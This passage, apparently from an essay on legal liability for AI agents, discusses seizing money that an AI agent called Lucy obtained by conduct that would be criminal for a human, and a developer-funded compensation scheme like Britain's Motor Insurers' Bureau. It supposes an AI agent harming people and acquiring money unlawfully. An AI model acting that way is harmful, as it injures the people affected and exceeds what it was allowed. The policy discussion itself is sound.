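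Seizing Lucy's money is another possibility. Civil forfeiture lets the government bring a case against property itself without convicting its owner, but it usually has to connect the property to a crime. If the crime requires intent and no person had any, the liability gap prevents seizure too. Congress would have to allow seizure when an agent obtained the money by conduct that would have been criminal for a human.

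Even if a court orders compensation for harm caused by an AI agent, there might be no money to pay it. Britain has a similar problem with untraceable drivers, and the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which is funded by insurers, compensates the people they injure. AI developers could pay into a similar fund. However, there would still be nobody to punish under criminal law, and developers would have little reason to be careful unless those with riskier models had to pay more.
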